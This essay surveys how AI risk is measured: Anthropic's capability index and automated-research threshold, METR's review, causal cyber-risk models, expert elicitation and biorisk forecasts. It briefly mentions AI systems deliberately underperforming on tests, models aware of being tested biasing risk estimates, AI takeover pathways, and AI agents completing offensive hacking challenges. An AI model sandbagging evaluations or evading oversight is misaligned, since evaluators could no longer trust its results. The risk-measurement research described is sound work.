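Anthropic uses a general score to check whether AI is doubling its rate of progress, one of the two conditions that would meet its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic previously tested its models on research tasks that a dangerous model would have to pass, but recent models passed nearly all of them. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview therefore introduced the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, calculated from hundreds of mostly private benchmarks.

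The argument is that if AI were greatly speeding up Anthropic's research, the general capability of its models would rise faster than before, so if it isn't rising faster, AI is not having that effect. If capability does rise faster, Anthropic has to find out why, because more staff or computing power could also be the cause. The first inference can fail because other influences can cancel out AI's effect. If AI made research 50% faster while a chip shortage slowed it by a third, the capability index would keep rising at its old pace.

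To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores of its best models over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. If the later line starts at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. If it starts at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of about 4.3, but the later line then covers only about two months. Anthropic writes that its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely.

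The index therefore could not rule out the danger, and Anthropic relied on other evidence. It had interviewed the people behind the main advances, who reported little help from AI. Any acceleration before Mythos Preview also had to come from earlier models. Staff estimated that the new model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall rate of progress, partly because experiments also need computing power. Claims that the model had made major discoveries on its own also looked weaker on closer inspection. These arguments are reasonable, but the decision now rested mostly on interviews and internal estimates that outsiders could not check.

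In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model's ability to speed up the company's research was in line with current trends. METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reached a more worrying conclusion in November. METR's main findings are in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| How much faster the general index is rising | Ratio |
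|---|---|
| Anthropic in April, depending on where the bend is | 1.86 to 4.3 |
| METR in November, main estimate (95% interval) | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is hard to say how far it applies to messier work. Readers cannot settle such questions themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*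 (2026).

People who have seen these figures disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed it by July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She quotes the company's stock market filing, in which it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, in its system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic again decided that the model did not meet the threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

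Part of this dispute is about a very small difference. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. An index whose result can be anything from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis, is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a commitment that takes effect at exactly 2 needs a more precise measure. The index did give a useful early warning in April, when Anthropic saw the bend and investigated.

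### Tests of behaviour don't share one factor

General scores are much worse at predicting propensities. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The correlations between capability and jailbreak resistance ranged from −28% to −43%.

Different tests of safe behaviour don't even measure the same thing. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models and analysed the results with a logistic curve like the one behind the ECI. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation and fitted badly. Three factors explained 77%. They correspond to how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests whose harm depends on the context.

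Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so the benchmark that rewards helpful answers had a correlation of about −0.7 with two that reward refusals. Averaging the eight benchmarks would partly cancel out these differences, so a model that refuses everything and one that refuses nothing could get similar scores despite posing very different risks. A general score may be a fair proxy for some dangerous abilities, but no comparable score exists for a model's behavior.

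### A study that could decide the matter

Nobody has yet measured, in several domains at once, how much dangerous capabilities vary among models of the same age and general score. Zhu's prediction test could be the basis for such a study. Researchers would calculate a general index without any tests of dangerous capabilities, use it to predict each model's results in hacking, biology and persuasion, and compare the predictions with the real results. They would have to leave the whole group of related tests out of the index, since one hacking test will predict another. Zhu recommends this stricter version but did not run it.

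The researchers should compare each model only with others released in the same few months. Too few leading models come out in any one quarter, so they would have to pool several years of these comparisons. Developers would need to supply versions that don't refuse requests. The sample should also include models trained specifically for hacking or biology, and models whose developers removed such material from the training data. General scores are most likely to fail to predict dangerous capabilities in these models, and a sample of ordinary chatbots would leave them out.

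The researchers could express the errors as months of progress and decide in advance how large an error would matter. If, as AISI's results suggest, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking, defenders have about that long to prepare before anyone can download a model with comparable skills. If general scores predicted hacking ability to within a few weeks, evaluators could use them to decide which models need closer testing. An error of six months would use up most or all of the defenders' time, so evaluators would have to test hacking directly in every new model.

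## Deriving weights from models of how harm happens

Evaluators who test hacking or biology directly still have to decide how much each test should count. One way is to build a causal model, which describes the steps from an AI system's abilities to some kind of damage and puts a number on each step. Evaluators can then use the model to estimate how much the damage grows when one of those abilities improves. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability scores are inputs to such a model, although most published assessments report the scores without modeling the harm.

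SaferAI published a detailed example in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine causal models of cyberattacks in which the attackers use AI.

### Building a causal model

Each scenario combines a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a type of attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* counts 560 possible combinations, far too many to model. Murray and colleagues removed unrealistic scenarios and near-duplicates, favoured attacks that have been common, and kept only scenarios where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The nine that remained range from amateurs sending phishing emails to state agencies stealing secrets.

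Each model calculates the expected damage per year as a product:

H = N × A × P × D

- N is the number of attackers of this kind.
- A is the number of attempts each of them makes in a year.
- P is the chance that an attempt succeeds.
- D is the average damage from a successful attempt, in dollars.

Separating N from A makes it possible to tell whether AI draws in new attackers or lets existing ones work faster.

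P is the most detailed part of the models. They divide each attack into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' goals into 14 groups, such as getting into a network. They include a stage only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. P is the product of the stages' probabilities of success, each estimated assuming the attacker completed the previous stage. Where either of two methods would work, the models use the formula for substitutes.

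SaferAI first filled in the numbers for a world without useful AI, mostly using data from before criminals widely used AI. Security experts reviewed these baselines. To check the process, SaferAI once falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to a reviewer, who disputed all three.

The next step links test scores to the factors. Murray and colleagues considered more than 20 cyber benchmarks and kept two: Cybench, with 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. They matched each factor to one of the two benchmarks and ranked the tasks by difficulty. For one scenario, security experts then estimated what value a factor would take if a given task were the hardest that the attackers' AI could solve. A language model simulating such experts made the estimates for the other eight scenarios.

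SaferAI represents each scenario as a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose arrows show which depend on which. Here the factors depend on the test scores, and the total damage depends on the factors. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to set limits on cyber risk, with phishing as a case study.

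Because the estimates are ranges, the last step is a simulation. A computer draws a value for every factor, multiplies the values to get a figure for yearly damage, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible figures. Each draw takes all its values from one expert, so a pessimist's estimates aren't mixed with other experts'. Multiplying everyone's best guesses would not give the average damage, because people tend to report the most likely value, and the average can be much higher when very large losses are possible.

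### A four-step example

Suppose an attack succeeds only if the attacker gets through four steps, and AI improves the first three.

| Step | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Share of the increase | Effect of another 0.01 on overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4% | 0.17 points |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 23% | 0.23 points |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 74% | 0.53 points |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0% | 0.20 points |
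| Whole attack | 3.6% | 16.0% | | |

The chances at steps 2 and 3 both rose by 0.20, but this tripled the chance at step 3 and raised the chance at step 2 by only 40%. Logarithms turn these factors into amounts that can be added. The overall chance grew by a factor of 4.43, whose natural logarithm is about 1.49. The four steps contribute ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.05, ln(0.70/0.50) = 0.34, ln(0.30/0.10) = 1.10 and ln(0.80/0.80) = 0, which add up to 1.49. Dividing each by the total gives the shares in the table, which add up to 101% because of rounding.

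Murray and colleagues calculate their shares using *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among its contributors. To apply it, we switch the steps from their old values to their new ones, one at a time, and record how much each switch adds. A step's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across all possible orders of switching.

If we measure the gain in percentage points, each step's contribution depends on the order in which the steps improve. Improving step 3 adds 7.2 points if it happens first but 10.6 if it happens last, because by then the other steps are more likely to succeed. In logarithms it always adds ln 3, since tripling one factor triples the product whatever the others are. All 24 orders therefore give the same answer, and each step's Shapley value is the logarithm of the factor by which its probability grew. The choice of scale matters little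 in this example, as Shapley values in percentage points would give shares of 4%, 24%, 72% and 0%.

### From shares to task weights

If each step had its own test, and each test measured only the skill needed for that step, we could use the shares as weights. To cover several scenarios, we could multiply each scenario's shares by the damage that AI adds in that scenario, then sum the results for each test.

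However, these shares describe how much each step contributed to a past increase, whereas a risk weight is the rate at which harm would rise with further improvement. The last column of the table gives that rate for each step. Step 4 has a share of zero because AI hasn't helped with it, but an increase of 0.01 there would raise overall success by more than the same increase at step 1. If we gave the test for step 4 no weight, the first AI system to help with that step would get no higher score for doing so.

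SaferAI's results contain a similar case. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, its later post about the project, examines ransomware attacks on small companies. The stage of moving from one computer to others in the network contributed little to the estimated rise in success with the best AI of late 2025, but it contributes more with a hypothetical AI system that solves every task in both benchmarks. Weights based on the 2025 shares would have underrated that skill shortly before it began to matter.

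A better way to weight a test is to multiply how much harm rises with the chance of success at a step by how much that chance rises with the test score. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and each success causes $1 million in damage. Expected annual damage is then $36 million without AI and about $160 million with it, and raising the chance of success at step 3 by another 0.01 adds $5.3 million. If a one-point gain on a 100-point test goes with a 0.005 gain in that chance, the test's weight is about $2.7 million per point.

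The second rate is much harder to estimate than the first. Estimating it requires assuming that a higher score reflects a real gain in skill, and that attackers could use this gain against real targets. Neither of the benchmarks SaferAI uses tests social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), so SaferAI has to infer AI's help with it from technical tasks. All nine models use the same two benchmarks, so they can't be used to weight any others. They do allow one comparison between the two, in the small-company scenario, where estimated damage depends much more on the BountyBench score than on the Cybench score, possibly because BountyBench's tasks are harder and more realistic.

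### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the estimated damage above the baseline. The largest percentage increase was for phishing by amateurs. Murray and colleagues chose scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, so this result doesn't show that AI increases damage from cyberattacks in general.

None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase across the scenarios. A factor could be crucial in one scenario and unimportant in another, although the number of attempts per attacker never contributed the most. A single set of weights for all cyber risk therefore needs an assumption about how common each kind of attacker is.

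Estimated damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The language model that made the estimates often generated arguments that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. It also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average.

The second effect can be large. The simulation calculates the average of a range as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the baseline for a cost runs from $1 million to $21 million, with $2 million most likely, the average is $5 million. If the estimate with AI runs from $2 million to $4 million, with $3 million most likely, the most likely cost has gone up by half, but the average has dropped to $3 million because the new range leaves out the very large losses. The two falls are therefore weak evidence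 that AI hinders anyone. The same effect gave some factors negative shares in other scenarios, and if we copied those into a danger score, better hacking would lower the score.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider the models more useful for relative comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. Task weights are also relative, but the narrow ranges distort both the totals and the comparisons between factors. Anyone who wants to derive weights from these models should at least redo the estimates with ranges as wide as the baseline's and check which results still hold.

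SaferAI defends publishing such rough numbers by pointing to nuclear power. The first big probabilistic study of reactor accidents, in 1975, drew so much criticism that the American regulator partly rejected it four years later. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the large failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 developed in this way. A causal model can evidently rank causes well even if its totals are poor. However, this is a single favourable case, and people who intend harm, unlike reactors, may look for another method when one is blocked.

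### Missing scenarios

A skill that is useful only in scenarios nobody has modelled gets a weight of zero. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, requires a complete set of known failure scenarios, or at least of classes of them. Nine out of 560 combinations falls far short of that, and the preference for attacks that have happened before makes new kinds less likely to be included. SaferAI accepts this for a 12-month forecast because it expects new kinds of attack to be probably a small part of the risk over that period.

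None of SaferAI's nine scenarios is about a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself from one machine to the next. This may be an important omission. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked a small group of experts what would happen if AI that can help create worms became widely available. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

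The nine models also measure all economic damage, most of which is not catastrophic. Suppose phishing costs $10 billion a year in small thefts, and attacks on power grids have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of costing $1 trillion. Phishing then causes ten times as much expected damage, but the power grid attacks cause all of the catastrophic harm. According to GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, companies' safety frameworks typically focus on large single events, whereas cybercrime causes harm through many separate incidents. To produce catastrophe weights, SaferAI would have to model the rare, very large losses separately. Murray and colleagues recommend this anyway, because experts find it hard to account for such losses when they estimate an average.

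### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying the chances of success at each step is correct only if each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. Across all attackers, the average chance of success at each step is 50%, and multiplying these averages gives an overall chance of 25%. The true figure is 41%, because most attackers who pass the first step are skilled, so 82% of those who pass it also pass the second. Murray and colleagues asked for conditional chances, but an expert who thinks of a typical attacker may still answer 50% for the second step.

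SaferAI treats the four main factors as independent, but they can also affect each other. A critic in the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment* objected that the number of attacks would rise sharply if they became very profitable. If the improvement in the four-step example doubled the number of attackers, damage would rise almost ninefold instead of by a factor of 4.4. The attribution would also be wrong, because it would assign nearly a third of the increase to the number of attackers, even though the extra attackers came because AI had made step 3 easier.

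The critic would rather ask experts directly for the total damage, so that the experts can allow for such effects themselves. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that when asked broad ones they may be imagining different scenarios without realising it. The critic may well be right about the total, but an estimate of total damage doesn't provide weights by itself, because it doesn't show which skills the damage depends on.

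If testers don't bring out an AI system's full ability, or the system deliberately underperforms, the estimate of every factor that depends on its scores will be too low. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* predicts that this possibility, once included in the model, would influence the result more than any other quantity.

### Defenders who adapt

All nine models assume that defences stay as they are. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, partly supports their argument. It says that AI strengthens both sides, but the costs may favour attackers.

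Defenders change the weights even when they respond slowly. If they push step 3 in the four-step example back to 0.10, overall success falls to 5.3%, and further gains at steps 1, 2 and 4 add only a third as much as before. Raising the probability at step 3 by another 0.01 still adds 0.53 percentage points to overall success. Strengthening defenses at one step therefore lowers the weight of every skill except the one needed there. If defenders neglect a step that used to stop most attackers, all the other skills become more dangerous.

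### How quickly the weights expire

SaferAI needed eight weeks and $10,000 to get the human estimates for one scenario. In eight weeks, AI systems' time horizons on cyber tasks would grow by about 30%, even at the rate AISI estimated before Mythos Preview.

The benchmarks also become too easy as models improve. Murray and colleagues used a Cybench score of 55% in their estimates for the best current AI. According to *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 solved every Cybench task that Anthropic ran. That model came out only two months after the SaferAI paper. A factor that depends on Cybench has the same value for every AI system that gets full marks, however much better the later ones are. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning from Stanford that models now take only months to master tests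 meant to challenge them for years.

New estimates and harder tests would fix this, but sometimes the steps themselves change. RAND ran a trial between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 people, half of whom could use AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI made no statistically significant difference to most results. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the share of people who finished by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Hardly anyone finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. AI helped novices most at the beginning, which the researchers attribute to basic knowledge and motivation.

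RAND later gave the same challenges to AI agents, which can carry out commands themselves. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved each challenge in under an hour, and that all of them together cost less than $20. The instructions contained no real hacking knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck.

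A causal model based on the first study would have included the chance that a novice understands the AI's advice and can act on it. Because this was a serious obstacle, the model would have given a large weight to skill at explaining things to beginners. When an agent does the work itself, that step disappears, and the weight moves to the ability to carry out a long task without help. Updating the numbers in the old model would not have produced the new weights, because its causal diagram was out of date.

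The second study was not a randomised trial, and it doesn't show that novices can now break into well-defended companies, because nobody was trying to detect or stop the attack. In at least one case, an AI model also built on progress that another model had left on the target. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need active defenders, which would make them more expensive and dependent on the defenders' skill.

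### Risks with and without a record

Cyber risk is among the easier cases for this method because people record some of the losses, which can be compared with a causal model's predictions. SaferAI has not yet made this comparison. The records are poor, since attackers rarely report their failures and victims often keep quiet. Insurance data fill few of the gaps because only about 1% of global cyber losses are insured, according to an estimate that BIS cites. AI and defences are also changing at the same time, so a rise in losses is hard to attribute to either.

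Nobody has records of AI systems escaping human control on a catastrophic scale. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looks for events similar enough to serve as a starting point, but acknowledges that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. A chain of steps may also be the wrong way to model some of these risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* distinguishes linear pathways, such as making and releasing a weapon, from non-linear ones, in which feedback loops and small failures combine in unforeseen ways. SaferAI hoped to extend its method to loss of control, but has since said it is taking a very different, more qualitative approach to that risk.

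A causal model can still help to compare skills within one loss-of-control scenario. For example, the four steps in the table might lead to an AI takeover, with nobody knowing whether the chance at step 4 is 0.8 or 0.0008. With the lower figure, the weights of the first three steps are a thousand times smaller, but their proportions stay the same, so a test for step 3 should still get more weight than a test for step 2. Step 4 would then have by far the largest weight, because the outcome would depend mostly on it. But whether the test for step 3 should get more weight than a test of ransomware skill depends on the unknown chance at step 4, which loss data can't supply.

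## Asking experts for the weights

A causal model needs a number for every step, but nobody has the records to supply those numbers for catastrophes. Capability tests can't supply them either, because they show that an AI model has a skill but provide little evidence of how often attackers would use it or how much damage would follow. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, and describe expert judgement as partly a way to compensate for weak tests.

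In structured methods, experts give numerical estimates of well-defined facts and state how sure they are. Others can challenge their reasoning, and the answers are combined by a stated rule. An ordinary poll collects opinions once and counts them. In the *Delphi method*, one of the structured methods, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. Limiting the questions to facts matters here because experts can estimate how many deaths a skill would add, but they have no special authority on how many deaths are as bad as the loss of free elections.

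### The IDEA protocol

IDEA is a version of Delphi whose name stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*:

1. Each expert studies the question and gives a private estimate.
2. A facilitator shows the group everyone's anonymous answers, and the experts discuss why they differ. They try to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, but they don't have to agree.
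3. Each expert gives a second private estimate.
4. An analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, usually by averaging them.

For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The extremes come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The analyst then converts all the ranges to the same level of confidence, often 80%. If B is the best guess, L the lowest value, C the stated confidence and S the common level, the new lower end is B − (B − L) × S/C, and the upper end works the same way. For example, if an expert is 60% sure that a criminal group makes between 2 and 11 attempts a year, with 5 as the best guess, the 80% range is 1 to 13.

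Discussion can remove large errors. One group had to predict how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would see per two-minute survey of an Australian reef. Everyone but one person guessed 0.5 or less, but that person's guess was so high that the average came to 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. (The median would have been 0.5 or less from the start, so some of this improvement was available without any discussion.)

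The starfish question was one of 14 about the Great Barrier Reef in a larger test by Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They divided 76 participants into eight groups and later compared the estimates with the real outcomes. The pooled estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and discussion improved both. This is good evidence for the protocol, but people who study a reef see new data about it regularly, and nobody has that kind of experience with AI catastrophes.

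Averaging the ends of the ranges can also hide disagreement. If one expert says 1 to 3 and another says 7 to 9, the average range is 4 to 6, which neither of them believes. An analyst can avoid this by averaging the experts' whole probability distributions, which keeps both possibilities.

### Weighting experts by their record

IDEA normally gives every expert equal weight. Cooke's *classical model* instead gives more weight to experts who do well on *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For each question, an expert typically gives three values. The true answer should fall below the lowest value 5% of the time, below the middle value half the time, and above the highest value 5% of the time. The *calibration score* is the probability that an expert with accurate ranges would miss these targets by at least as much as this expert did. The *information score*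 is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and an expert whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight.

Suppose three experts answer 20 seed questions and then estimate the chance that an attacker with AI gets through the third step of an attack.

| Expert | True answers below, in the lower part, in the upper part and above the range | Calibration | Information | Weight | Estimate |
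|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| B | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 1.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The pooled estimate is 0.40 with equal weights and 0.23 with Cooke's weights. In the four-step attack discussed earlier, this would lower the overall chance of success from 21% to 12%. Expert C gives the narrowest ranges but misses half the answers, so C gets zero weight under Cooke's method. That is sensible if C is as overconfident about AI as about the seed questions, but a mistake if C is the only one of the three who understands AI.

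The evidence favours performance weights but has gaps. Cooke and Goossens compared them with equal weights in 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that they judged the results using the same formula and seed questions that had set the weights. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) avoids this by testing on new questions, in a simulation with eight experts and 20 seed questions. Performance weights reduced the error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. A version that also optimised the weights put nearly all the weight on one or two experts and gained little or nothing.

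In the simulation, the method also unfairly penalised well-calibrated experts when the seed questions were related, because one wrong assumption then produced several misses. Seed questions about AI would often be related, since many would concern the same few models. There may also be too few seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. When *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of language models answering exam questions, accuracy rose from 85.85% with five seed questions per subject to 87.42% with fifty.

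### From a hacking puzzle to a chance of success

SaferAI ran two studies of cyber risk that followed IDEA and did not weight experts by their record. The pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), covered one step of an attack. In its scenario, a criminal group has tricked its way into a large company's systems and now has to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

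The experts looked at five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest its AI model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes for a private estimate, five for discussion and two and a half for a second estimate. Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven answered for every task. The researchers discarded answers from two experts who had misread the question.

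The experts thought that early-2025 models raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. Models have since mastered Cybench, so the higher range should now apply, but there is no record of criminals' success rates to compare it with.

The range was wide mainly because the experts worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. The other thought that performance on tidy puzzles is a poor guide to the messy work of making real malware, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. On the fourth task, the remaining members of the first group settled on 55% to 60%, which is 30 to 35 points above the baseline. One expert in the second group started at 35%, only 10 points above it, so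 the first group would give the same benchmark about three times as much weight as that expert would. The organisers had put colleagues into different groups, so the split was probably due more to the discussions, or to chance, than to where people worked.

Framing may also have affected the answers. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimates each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty. In the second group, all the final estimates for the first three tasks were between 25.5% and 30%, close to the baseline the group had been given. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues warn that people stick to background figures, and they suggest withholding such figures until after the first estimate. A study of added risk needs a baseline, but researchers could ask the experts for their own before giving them one.

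Two experts also gave a lower chance of success for the third task than for the second, although the third had taken the fastest human team almost three times as long. One of them explained that the third task was tedious rather than creative. This is a fair comment on the task, but a model that can solve the third task should also be able to solve the second, so it can't be less useful to criminals than a model that can solve only the second.

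For the later and larger study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part. These nine estimated the factors in one causal model of ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to give about 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. They had to include ranges and reasons, and then revise their estimates after an online workshop.

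Murray and colleagues checked whether experts who disagreed with the group were also less sure of themselves. For each expert, they correlated the width of the expert's ranges with the distance between the expert's best guesses and the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were hardly less confident when their guesses were far from the average. This may be a sign of overconfidence, but it doesn't show who was right, since an outlier may know something the others don't. Some experts also made plain mistakes. One gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

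### Simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, which both Claude and human experts assessed, Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also varied less than the human ones, and sometimes predicted that a model that could solve harder tasks would provide less help.

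In a causal model these gaps multiply. If two quantities are each 70% too low, their product is too low by a factor of about 11, and the human experts' estimates of the total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones. Nobody knows which were closer to the truth. But using human estimates for ransomware against small companies and simulated ones for the other eight scenarios would give the ransomware scenario too much weight merely because people had assessed it.

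Jackson and colleagues raise the more basic concern that an AI model would be helping to judge the danger of systems like itself. They worry that the resulting bias could grow as models become more capable and more aware of being tested. They don't rule out simulated experts, because few people understand both AI and a field such as virology, but they want human oversight and checks against real outcomes. A simulated panel seems most useful for identifying which estimates matter most, so the few human experts can spend their time on those.

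### Ranking 24 risks

The largest expert study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a three-round Delphi study conducted in late 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited, 214 completed all the rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each of the 24 risks. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy.

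The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before. The average was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for the centralisation of power. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the averages fell to 12%, 12% and 11%.

These figures are very high. If 18 risks at 10% each were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate that chance, and note that the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, since AI that helps make a biological weapon could count under either of the top two. The financial threshold is also low compared with a million deaths, so an expert could have been thinking mainly of financial losses. Saeri and colleagues add that their experts have no proven record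 in forecasting, may be unusually worried because they volunteered, and rated their own specialities.

The ranking could still help evaluators notice what they have left out. Centralisation of power came near the top, and none of the four lists of dangerous capabilities discussed earlier includes it. But a ranking of risks can't be converted into weights for tasks. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a state's autonomous weapons and a lone criminal's malware, which call for different tests. Competition between developers also ranked among the top five, but it isn't a model capability.

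The total size of a risk doesn't determine the weights either, because a test's weight should depend on how much a higher score would add to the risk. Suppose experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21% for weapons and 13% for false information. If ten more points on a biology test would raise the weapons risk by one percentage point, and ten more points on a writing test would raise the false information risk by two, the writing test should get twice the weight.

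### Forecasts of biological risk

Forecasts that depend on a test result come much closer to risk weights. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert forecast was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. That increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

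This figure probably overstates the weight of the troubleshooting skill. If AI matches top virologists on one test, it is probably also better at planning, chemistry and other skills, and the experts may have taken this into account. The question should therefore hold those other skills fixed. The weight also depends on safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if there were also protections against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders.

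Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025.

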